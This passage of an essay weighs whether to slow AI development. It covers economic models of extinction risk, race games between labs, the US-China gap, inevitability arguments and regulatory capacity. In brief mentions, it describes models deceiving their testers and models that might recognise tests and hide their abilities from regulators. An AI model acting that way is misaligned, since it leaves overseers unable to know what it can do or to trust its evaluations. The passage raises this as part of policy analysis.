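Another reader replied that people could speed up the beneficial uses of AI separately. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is valuable to biologists and very different from the language models that cause most of the worry. Governments could fund more tools like it while slowing the development of general-purpose systems.

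Barnett doubts this would achieve much. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He thinks curing cancer or ageing will similarly take progress across the whole economy, and that AI agents able to do many different jobs will contribute far more than AlphaFold. The ability that makes those agents useful also makes them dangerous, so he sees no way to get the benefits without the risk.

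He's probably right that specialised tools can't deliver everything. But if they could prevent half the deaths that general-purpose AI would prevent, delaying general-purpose AI would lead to half as many deaths as it would without them. Scientists could also keep using existing models while the training of new ones slowed.

### Jones's dilemma

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of growth and longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with a society that runs a powerful AI for T years. Each year consumption grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. The society should carry on as long as

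δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, judging by what they pay to avoid danger, and consume about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6. If AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, the break-even risk is therefore 10 divided by 6, or about 1.7 per cent a year.

Jones tries two values for the risk, 1 and 2 per cent a year, and says they are made up for illustration. At 2 per cent, the society should switch the AI off immediately. At 1 per cent, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, doubling somebody's consumption is worth the same to them however rich they are. When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve a life.

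With γ at 1, the society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. The value of life rises with income, so in this model poor people have more reason than rich people to accept the risk.

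The second model compares using the AI with never using it. All the danger comes at the start, and a successful AI may lengthen lives as well as raise consumption. If U₀ is total well-being without AI and U₁ is total well-being with a successful AI, the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁.

Jones assumes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. In the table, "longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200.

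| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and longer lives | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and longer lives | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With γ at 2, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent, while 10 per cent growth with doubled lifespans would justify 29 per cent. Once people are comfortable, more money does little for them, but an extra century of life is still worth a lot. The promise of medical progress is therefore a much better reason than wealth to take risks with AI. Many economists consider a γ of 2 or more realistic, and at those values someone who expects AI to bring riches but few cures should be very cautious.

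In this model, caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption without longer lives, and γ is 2, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also lengthens lives, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives too.

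That result assumes that the only choice is between AI now and AI never. If people could wait ten years and then build a safer AI, nearly all those future generations would get their longer lives anyway, and accepting a 91 per cent risk would make no sense. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out safety research and the option of delay. The model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would dispute that, because only extinction ends humanity.

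Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. The code behind the original results sometimes failed to find the best decision, and a corrected version in August 2025 showed that a pause was worthwhile in some cases. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a follow-up paper on how much society should spend on reducing the danger, which the model also left out.

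### The best time to launch

Bostrom returned to the subject 23 years after "Astronomical Waste", this time counting only people already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without superintelligence, everyone now living will die, most within a few decades.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everybody's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live for about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

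(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below about 97 per cent. If AI would raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit is 33 per cent.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that this calculation would equally favour killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading.

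The more useful model lets people choose the date. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. Somebody alive today can then expect to live, if the launch comes after t years, for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

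t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this comes out negative.

Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The best wait is eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. In both cases people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If the risk halves each year, they should wait until it reaches about 3 per cent. If it starts at 20 per cent and falls by only a hundredth each year, they should launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

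These waits are short largely because the assumed death rate of 2.5 per cent a year (1 in 40) is over three times the real figure of 0.77 per cent. People's risk of dying is low for most of their lives and much higher in old age, so fewer people would die during a short wait than Bostrom's equation implies. With the real rate, even allowing for ageing during the wait, the best delay in the 20 per cent example grows from eight months to about ten years, by which time the risk at launch is below 7 per cent.

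The best launch date also shifts with other assumptions, so no single date is reliable. Discounting the future at 3 per cent a year lengthens the original eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. Adding some reluctance to gamble with long lives then makes the best wait 1.1 years.

Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. He summarises his answer as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it. He assumes that safety improves quickly just after the system exists and more slowly later, because researchers can learn more about a dangerous system once they have it to study. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and then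 5 per cent a year. If the system is ready now, with a risk of 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause lasts about 16 months.

This advice is appealing if somebody can really impose a pause once the system is built. Companies that have raced to build it would have to leave it unused just when it became most valuable, and it would have to be safe enough to study. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might go wrong and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

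His model also gives some support to those who want medical progress without general-purpose AI. If people became confident that a treatment would soon slow age-related decline by 90 per cent, it could make sense for them to wait much longer for AI, perhaps 50 years. The model shows why people who agree about AI's dangers might still want different launch dates. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, who have more to lose.

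### Why the same author's papers point in different directions

The two papers differ mainly in whose lives they count. "Astronomical Waste" counts everyone who might ever live, so a year's delay loses perhaps a billionth of what is at stake. The 2026 paper counts only people who already exist, many of whom would die during a long delay. A person could accept both calculations without changing their mind about how dangerous AI is. "Astronomical Waste" also notes that people who care only about those now alive have more reason to want speed.

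In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom attacks the later paper as a case for accelerationism, which he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Other readers asked why Bostrom had chosen an ethical view that ignores future people. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse that view all things considered, but he thinks it may deserve some weight in a "moral parliament", a method of making decisions by combining several ethical theories.

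Most people probably care about the future more than the 2026 paper assumes and less than the 2003 paper assumes. One participant argued that falling births and continued fossil fuel use show how little people care about distant descendants. Another answered that governments plan to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries. These examples don't show how much risk people would take with humanity's survival, but even a little concern for future generations can make a large difference.

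A reader tested this with Bostrom's own equation, supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the death rate Bostrom chose and on caring almost only about people now alive.

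### How much risk does a year remove?

To use any of these calculations, we need to know how much a year's delay would lower the risk, and nobody has measured that. Jones leaves it out. Bostrom tries annual reductions in risk from zero to 99 per cent. Barnett thinks the benefit is close to zero, but he infers this from the history of other technologies.

An estimate of the danger from AI can't replace an estimate of how much a delay would reduce it. Suppose two people both put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent. If one thinks safety research will cut that risk by a tenth in the next year, a year's delay removes one percentage point, which is above the threshold of 0.77 points. If the other thinks it will cut the risk by a hundredth, the delay removes only 0.1 points and loses more lives than it saves.

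It would be hard to measure how much risk a year of delay removes, even with a great deal of money. Researchers can count how often a model deceives its testers and check whether next year's model does it less often. But nobody knows how much a fall in that count reduces the chance of a catastrophe, since no AI has caused one on this scale. A year spent testing a finished system might also remove far more risk than a year spent waiting for it, and a year without any safety work might remove none. If a slowdown moved the work to less careful developers, the risk could even rise.

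## Would a slowdown only hand the lead to a rival?

Accelerationists have two reasons for thinking that a slowdown would just pass the work to someone else. The race argument is that a company or country that slowed down would lose its lead to one that didn't. The inevitability argument is that nobody can stop the technology, so people can only choose who builds it and when. The race argument would no longer apply if all the rivals slowed down together, but if the inevitability argument is right, they never will, or somebody else will take their place.

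### A race between two companies

Suppose two equally advanced companies must each decide whether to race or hold back. Leading alone is worth 10 to a company, being level is worth 6 and being behind is worth 2. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. The chance of catastrophe is zero if neither races, 10 per cent if one races and 20 per cent if both do. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the best choice depends on the danger.

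| Company A's expected value | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| A races | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 9 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 4.8 instead of 1.8 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 4.8 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

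Now suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent if one company races and 70 per cent if both do.

| Company A's expected value | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| A races | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 |

A company still does best to race if its rival races, but it now does better by holding back if the rival does too. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start racing. But each needs to trust the other. With these numbers, a company should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to do the same.

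The change happens when the danger from a single racer passes 40 per cent, because a 60 per cent chance of getting 10 is worth the same as a certain 6. Companies in this example run such a high risk only because leading is worth so much more than being level. If leading were worth 7, the change would happen at about 14 per cent.

The companies may also disagree about the danger, and a confident company can then draw a worried one into a race. Suppose B believes the first table and A believes the second. B will race whatever A does. A knows this, so its best response is to race too, even though it expects a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe.

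Even in the prisoner's dilemma, companies can keep to an agreement without a court or fines if they can watch each other. Suppose company A promises to hold back but secretly races. If company B notices early enough to start racing as well, A's payoff is 4.8 instead of 9. A does better by keeping its promise once B has more than a 71 per cent chance of noticing in time.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the American companies in these terms in July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to support an international system for limiting the speed of AI development. They wrote that no company could risk slowing down alone. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming explosion in machine intelligence to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Someone who thinks the danger is that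 great is probably in the second game and would willingly hold back if others did.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) reached a similar result with different numbers. She also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and some of its safety research helps the other side. In one example, unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of destroying humanity and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the rival puts no effort into safety and you put all of yours into it, you are certain to lose the race, but half of your safety work benefits the rival.

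In Grace's model, the best choice is to spend everything on safety rather than racing, because bringing a reckless rival halfway to full safety is worth more than an even chance of winning with no safety work. The example assumes that the rival will use the safety research and would usually do something tolerable with its victory. Someone who expects a rival to ignore the research, or to set up a permanent tyranny, could reasonably conclude that racing is better.

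### How much safety would competing teams give up?

In the two-company game, each side either races or holds back. Real developers can also cut corners a little at a time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of

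c − s

builds its AI first. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins and cutting corners gains little. When μ is small, a weak team can win by being reckless.

A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

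Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, it raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But one time in n it would have won anyway, and now it faces a slightly greater chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

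If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, because recklessness is their best hope of winning. If everybody knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. It can afford to be careful only if it is well ahead. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
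|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, except in some cases where capability matters more and each team knows only its own. If μ is 4 and e is 0.5, for example, five teams are slightly safer than two, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

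The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In this example, two bitter rivals who know nothing about each other take full precautions, but the risk rises to 42 per cent once they can compare their capabilities. AI companies are probably closest to the last column, since anyone can test a rival's released models.

This doesn't mean that secrecy is the right policy. The teams in the model can't make agreements, so they use information only to decide how much risk to take. Rivals who have agreed to hold back need to know whether the other side is keeping its promise. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, and acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

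The model also assumes a single race that ends when the first AI appears, whereas companies release a new system every few months and can learn from the last one. In the model, a large lead allows the winner to be careful, but a real company might not use its lead that way.

### How far behind is China?

The race argument is usually about China. If Chinese companies built superintelligence first, a government that imprisons its critics could gain enormous military and police power. If only American companies slowed down, the most dangerous work might also move to places not covered by American law. Many people who want a slowdown share these concerns. In the September 2026 essay where he called for one, Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. The argument is also convenient for American AI companies, because it gives the US government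 a reason not to regulate them.

According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A Mozilla study, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gave the same figure for Chinese open-weight models. By late November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. He cited American export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger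 one.

The gap looks very different on other measures. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. This could be consistent with a gap of several months, because a small difference in test scores can take a long time to make up. In July, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, scored 32.2 per cent on British and American tests of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

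China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, which likes to show that China is catching up. But many Americans also benefit from making the gap look small, including companies that want lighter rules and officials who want stricter export controls. China looks further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

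### How long could America slow down alone?

Part of China's AI progress depends on the United States and would probably slow down if American companies did, so we can't tell from today's gap how long the United States could slow down before China caught up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this point by separating the progress that comes from China's own chips, researchers and data from the progress that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models.

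Suppose the American lead is seven months and American progress falls to half its usual speed. If Chinese progress continues at full speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, and China catches up after 14 months. American AI will then be seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. American companies can delay AI by only seven months in total before they lose the lead, no matter how they spread out the slowdown.

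But if Chinese progress also slows by a quarter because there is less to copy, China takes 28 months to catch up and American AI is delayed by 14 months. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. On these numbers, the United States could gain that year by slowing down unilaterally only if China's progress depended heavily on American progress. Better security against theft and distillation would therefore make a slowdown safer and make it harder for China to catch up.

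The race argument also depends on whether a lost lead can be regained. If AI keeps improving steadily, losing the lead for a few months would be unwelcome but not final, as in most industries. The argument is much stronger if recursive self-improvement would let the leader pull away for good. But people would then also have the least time to notice and correct a dangerous mistake, so anyone who raises the value of winning for this reason should also raise the probability of disaster. In the two-company game, the first change makes racing more attractive, while the second makes it less so.

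### China's answer, and what inspectors could check

Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed the calls for a slowdown. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported in September 2026 that President Trump wanted to keep America's lead and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry accused the Americans of fearmongering, and Beijing said the calls came from a Cold War playbook.

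This wasn't a refusal of equal limits. Amodei's essay asked for a slowdown but also argued that China must not take the lead, so a Chinese official could easily read it as a plan to stay ahead. Grace noticed another weakness in using China as a reason to do nothing. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could get an American slowdown by offering to slow down too. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that each side will slow down only if it believes the other will. That describes the second game, in which two frightened rivals could both hold back if they trusted each other.

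Inspectors could help create that trust. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. The largest data centres use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and satellites can photograph them. Inspectors could count the chips, measure the power and check the records of what each building is for.

Finding out what the chips are doing would be much harder. A company can use the same machines to serve customers one week and train a model the next. Researchers can also discover a better training method with a fairly small experiment that satellites would not detect, and better methods reduce the number of chips a cheat would need to hide. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on AI research, but would become less effective over time.

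Inspectors inside the companies could see more. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, at the same level as its own employees. Governments would be reluctant to give foreigners similar access, but they have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile factories for 13 years.

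### Is the technology inevitable?

If the inevitability argument is right, all this effort is pointless. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the bottom. The three founded the automation start-up Mechanize, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

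Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of making aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They conclude that inventions appear soon after the necessary earlier discoveries, and that AI is following this pattern. By their estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

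They also compare societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had been separate for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, money, cities built on grids, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that most problems have only one efficient solution, which any society will eventually find.

These examples are good evidence that a single inventor rarely matters much. If Bell had given up, Gray would have given us the telephone. But nobody was trying to stop either of them, so the examples aren't evidence of what happens when governments restrict everyone who wants to build a technology.

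People don't always act quickly on a useful discovery, either. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but as Grace points out, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* adds that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

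A defender of inevitability can answer that Mexico has wheels now. Drago complains that this makes the theory impossible to disprove, because a defender can always say that a society without a technology will adopt it later or that the technology wasn't important enough. He gives renewable energy as an example of people deciding what comes next. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal. This shows that people can speed up a safer alternative, though the world still burns more coal than in 2000.

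Drago also suspects that Mechanize calls its goal inevitable to recruit people, and asks why anyone would need to work for something that is bound to happen. This is a little unfair, because a company can make a lot of money by being early to build something inevitable. But the question does draw attention to a concession by Barnett and colleagues, who accept that people might delay a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that people can give it up for good. Hardly anyone asking for a slowdown needs more than that. A delay of a few years could be enough to make AI safer, even if the same technology is built in the end.

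Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the history of predictions that artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people across a wide range of tasks) will transform society. It finds that these predictions rest on beliefs about history that engineering knowledge cannot settle. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, and he later predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A century later the forecaster Theodore Modis made the opposite mistake, predicting that internet use in America would level off at about 72 per cent, when it is now about 92 per cent.

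AI has advanced quickly since Fisher and Severini wrote, which makes it easier to believe that such systems are possible but doesn't show that nobody could restrain them. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that the advantages of superintelligence are so large that people will stop at nothing to get it first. Fisher and Severini reply that if the technology becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. This would happen in the second game, where a company holds back only if it thinks there is a reasonable chance that its rival will too. In the first game the belief makes no difference, because the company would race anyway.

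### Technologies that people have held back

Grace lists many valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and whole areas of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about half a million people a year. This example shows that restraint can be a mistake, but also that a large benefit doesn't guarantee that a technology will be developed. Grace also observes that regulators don't need to understand a technology well to slow it down, since clumsy rules often do so.

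Human cloning is one of the clearest cases of countries holding back a technology. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Many countries ban it, although no binding worldwide treaty requires them to. China also imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of human babies, even though a country that improved its citizens' genes might gain an advantage. Barnett and colleagues reply that the advantage would take decades to appear, so one generation of restraint shows little. The distinction is fair, because a company can profit from a better AI model within weeks.

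They consider nuclear weapons a better comparison than nuclear energy. A country can burn coal instead of using nuclear power, but it has no substitute for a nuclear bomb, and several countries built bombs despite international efforts to prevent it. Those efforts still achieved a lot. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine. Other countries have held back partly because inspectors can watch for the production of bomb fuel, and partly because many of them have a powerful ally.

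The ban on biological weapons shows the danger of relying on promises that nobody checks. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and a treaty banned these weapons in 1972 without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It gained no decisive advantage, because germs are hard to control and make poor weapons for most military purposes. Advanced AI would be far more useful to a country that cheated on an AI agreement.

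The most ambitious attempt to stop an arms race failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from mining onwards, and inspect every country. No great power could veto punishment for violations. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone discussed inspections. It refused to support the plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

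In the two-company game both sides start even, but in 1946 only one country had the bomb. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop while it was behind and trust the Americans to give up their lead later. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, so perhaps no offer would have persuaded him. An AI agreement would face a similar obstacle if it froze China several months behind the United States. China would have more reason to accept if the agreement also gave it a share of the benefits, or if Chinese leaders came to think AI was as likely to destroy them as to help them.

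Barnett and colleagues also describe restrictions that collapsed. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but couldn't stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but within five years the software had spread around the world. The books, designs and software were all easy to copy, and plenty of people wanted them. A finished AI model is just as easy to copy, and the demand is enormous. But the factories that make the most advanced chips are very hard to copy, and in that respect AI resembles nuclear weapons. A permanent ban would probably fail, but governments that controlled the chips could plausibly delay new frontier models by some years.

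### Would a pause store up a later jump?

Some people who worry about AI oppose a pause because they expect it to create an "overhang". If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, unused computing power builds up. When the pause ends, somebody can use it all at once, and AI may improve more suddenly than it would have without the pause.

For example, suppose the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year. Without a pause, developers would train a model with three times today's computing power after one year and one with nine times after two, so people could study the first before the second arrived. After a two-year pause, the next model could use nine times today's computing power, and nobody would have had any experience with a model in between.

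Grace considers several versions of this objection. Steady progress might prevent any one developer from suddenly getting far ahead and give everybody a more accurate idea of what AI can do. Safety research may also be more useful when researchers have advanced systems to study, as Bostrom assumed when he recommended a late pause. If a country can delay for only a limited time, perhaps because it is seven months ahead of its rival, it might do better to wait until the systems are more dangerous before slowing down. Grace finds all of these arguments plausible but thinks any of them could be wrong.

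One reply is that the stock of chips would grow more slowly during a pause, because companies buy chips expecting to make money from better models. If a long pause cut the growth in computing power from threefold to one and a half times a year, the jump in computing power after two years would be 2.25-fold instead of ninefold. Developers would also have missed the intermediate models they usually learn from, so they might not be able to use all the extra chips well at first. But researchers could keep improving training methods with small experiments, which would make the jump bigger.

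Governments could also lift the pause gradually. In the same example, even if chips had kept piling up, a rule could let the largest training run triple in size every six months after the pause. Developers would then use up the backlog in two years, in steps no larger than before but twice as frequent. But somebody would have to enforce the rule just when companies had the most unused computing power and the most to gain by breaking it. The overhang objection is therefore strongest against a sudden halt with no plan for ending it, and much weaker against a steady limit on the speed of development, which lets people see each step before the next.

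## Why might political institutions fail to steer AI?

Slowing AI down would require someone to set limits on how fast it develops, catch the companies that break them and decide when to lift them. In practice that means governments, and many people who want AI to slow down doubt that governments can do this. They doubt political capacity, which is the ability of political institutions to understand a technology, decide about it in time, enforce the decision and use their power for the public good. A government can fail at any one of these while doing well at the others. For example, a ministry with excellent engineers achieves little if parliament takes six years to vote. A well-informed government that acts quickly and enforces its rules efficiently could be the most dangerous kind if its leaders intend to keep power permanently.

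### Understanding the technology

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma. To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology, which is seldom possible. Early on, they could easily change it but don't know enough about its effects to justify interfering. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

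Cars show how a technology becomes harder to control once people depend on it. In 1910 a city could have planned its streets around almost any number of cars. By the 1950s, when scientists traced the smog in Los Angeles largely to exhaust fumes, millions of Americans lived in suburbs they couldn't leave without driving. The obstacle is political as well as physical. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions arrange their lives around a technology, and those with an interest in keeping it then resist control. A company that has replaced its call centre with an AI model will lobby hard against a law that takes the model away.

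Friedrich Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, which effective accelerationists use against central planning, makes the problem look worse. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies it to lawmaking. To write the best possible rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to know how well the sensors and software work, how much risk people in each town will accept, how much convenience they would give up for safety, and how snow and potholes affect the answer. Engineers could supply the technical facts, but nobody could collect the rest, because people often don't know what they want until they have to choose. Dickinson, who had recently bought a house, couldn't have said how much fire insurance was right for it until buying the policy.

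Dickinson adds that after a century of research scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for us, and he doubts that legislators can write wise laws about generative AI. But legislators were right to ban drunk driving without settling the question about moderate drinking. Hayek's argument is strong against detailed rules that try to perfect ordinary products, but much weaker against rules meant to prevent a few terrible outcomes, because legislators don't need local knowledge to know that people don't want someone to make a plague at home.

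AI companies hold much of what is known about their systems. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven advantages that developers have over anyone trying to prove something about those systems: the model itself, data, design documents, usage logs, expertise, computing power, and analysis software. Public debate has mostly been about access to the model, but a regulator with a copy of a frontier model would learn very little without the staff and chips to test it. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, reported a severe shortage of federal employees with AI expertise, partly because the government pays too little to attract them.

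Officials know least about the models that companies use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently discover which of these systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. If recursive self-improvement takes off, a company's most capable model could spend months helping to build its successor before any customer or official sees it.

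Money and disclosure laws could narrow most of these gaps. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes one that they might not. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges, but nobody has an equivalent way to find out what a very capable AI system can do. Regulators today mostly know enough to talk sensibly with developers, though not enough to build the systems. That will not be enough if models learn to recognise tests and conceal their abilities. However, such concealment would be nearly as much of a problem for developers, who already can't always predict how their systems will behave, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is therefore a reason to be careful with AI, but hardly a reason to leave the decision to the companies.

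### Deciding in time

Regulatory lag, which legal scholars call "the pacing problem", is the gap between the speed of a technology and the speed of law. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces the term to work by Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, among others. The lag arises partly because legislators write laws as if circumstances won't change. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that about half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, including many that occur naturally in food. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts held that only Congress could change the law, and Congress didn't relax it for pesticide residues until 1996.

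Institutions have also become slower. A legislature can deal with only a few subjects in each session, and often takes up a new one only after a scandal or a disaster. American agencies have to produce so much analysis to defend a new rule in court that some put off revising old ones. Courts are slow by design. When appeal judges ruled on Microsoft's treatment of its competitors in 2001, they complained that the conduct was already six years old, a long time in the computer industry.

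Passing laws faster would remove only some of the delay. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, distinguishes three delays: officials take time to notice a change, institutions take time to respond, and adjusting who gains and who loses takes further time. If nobody collects figures on which jobs robots are taking over, legislators can't respond to the change, however quickly they vote.

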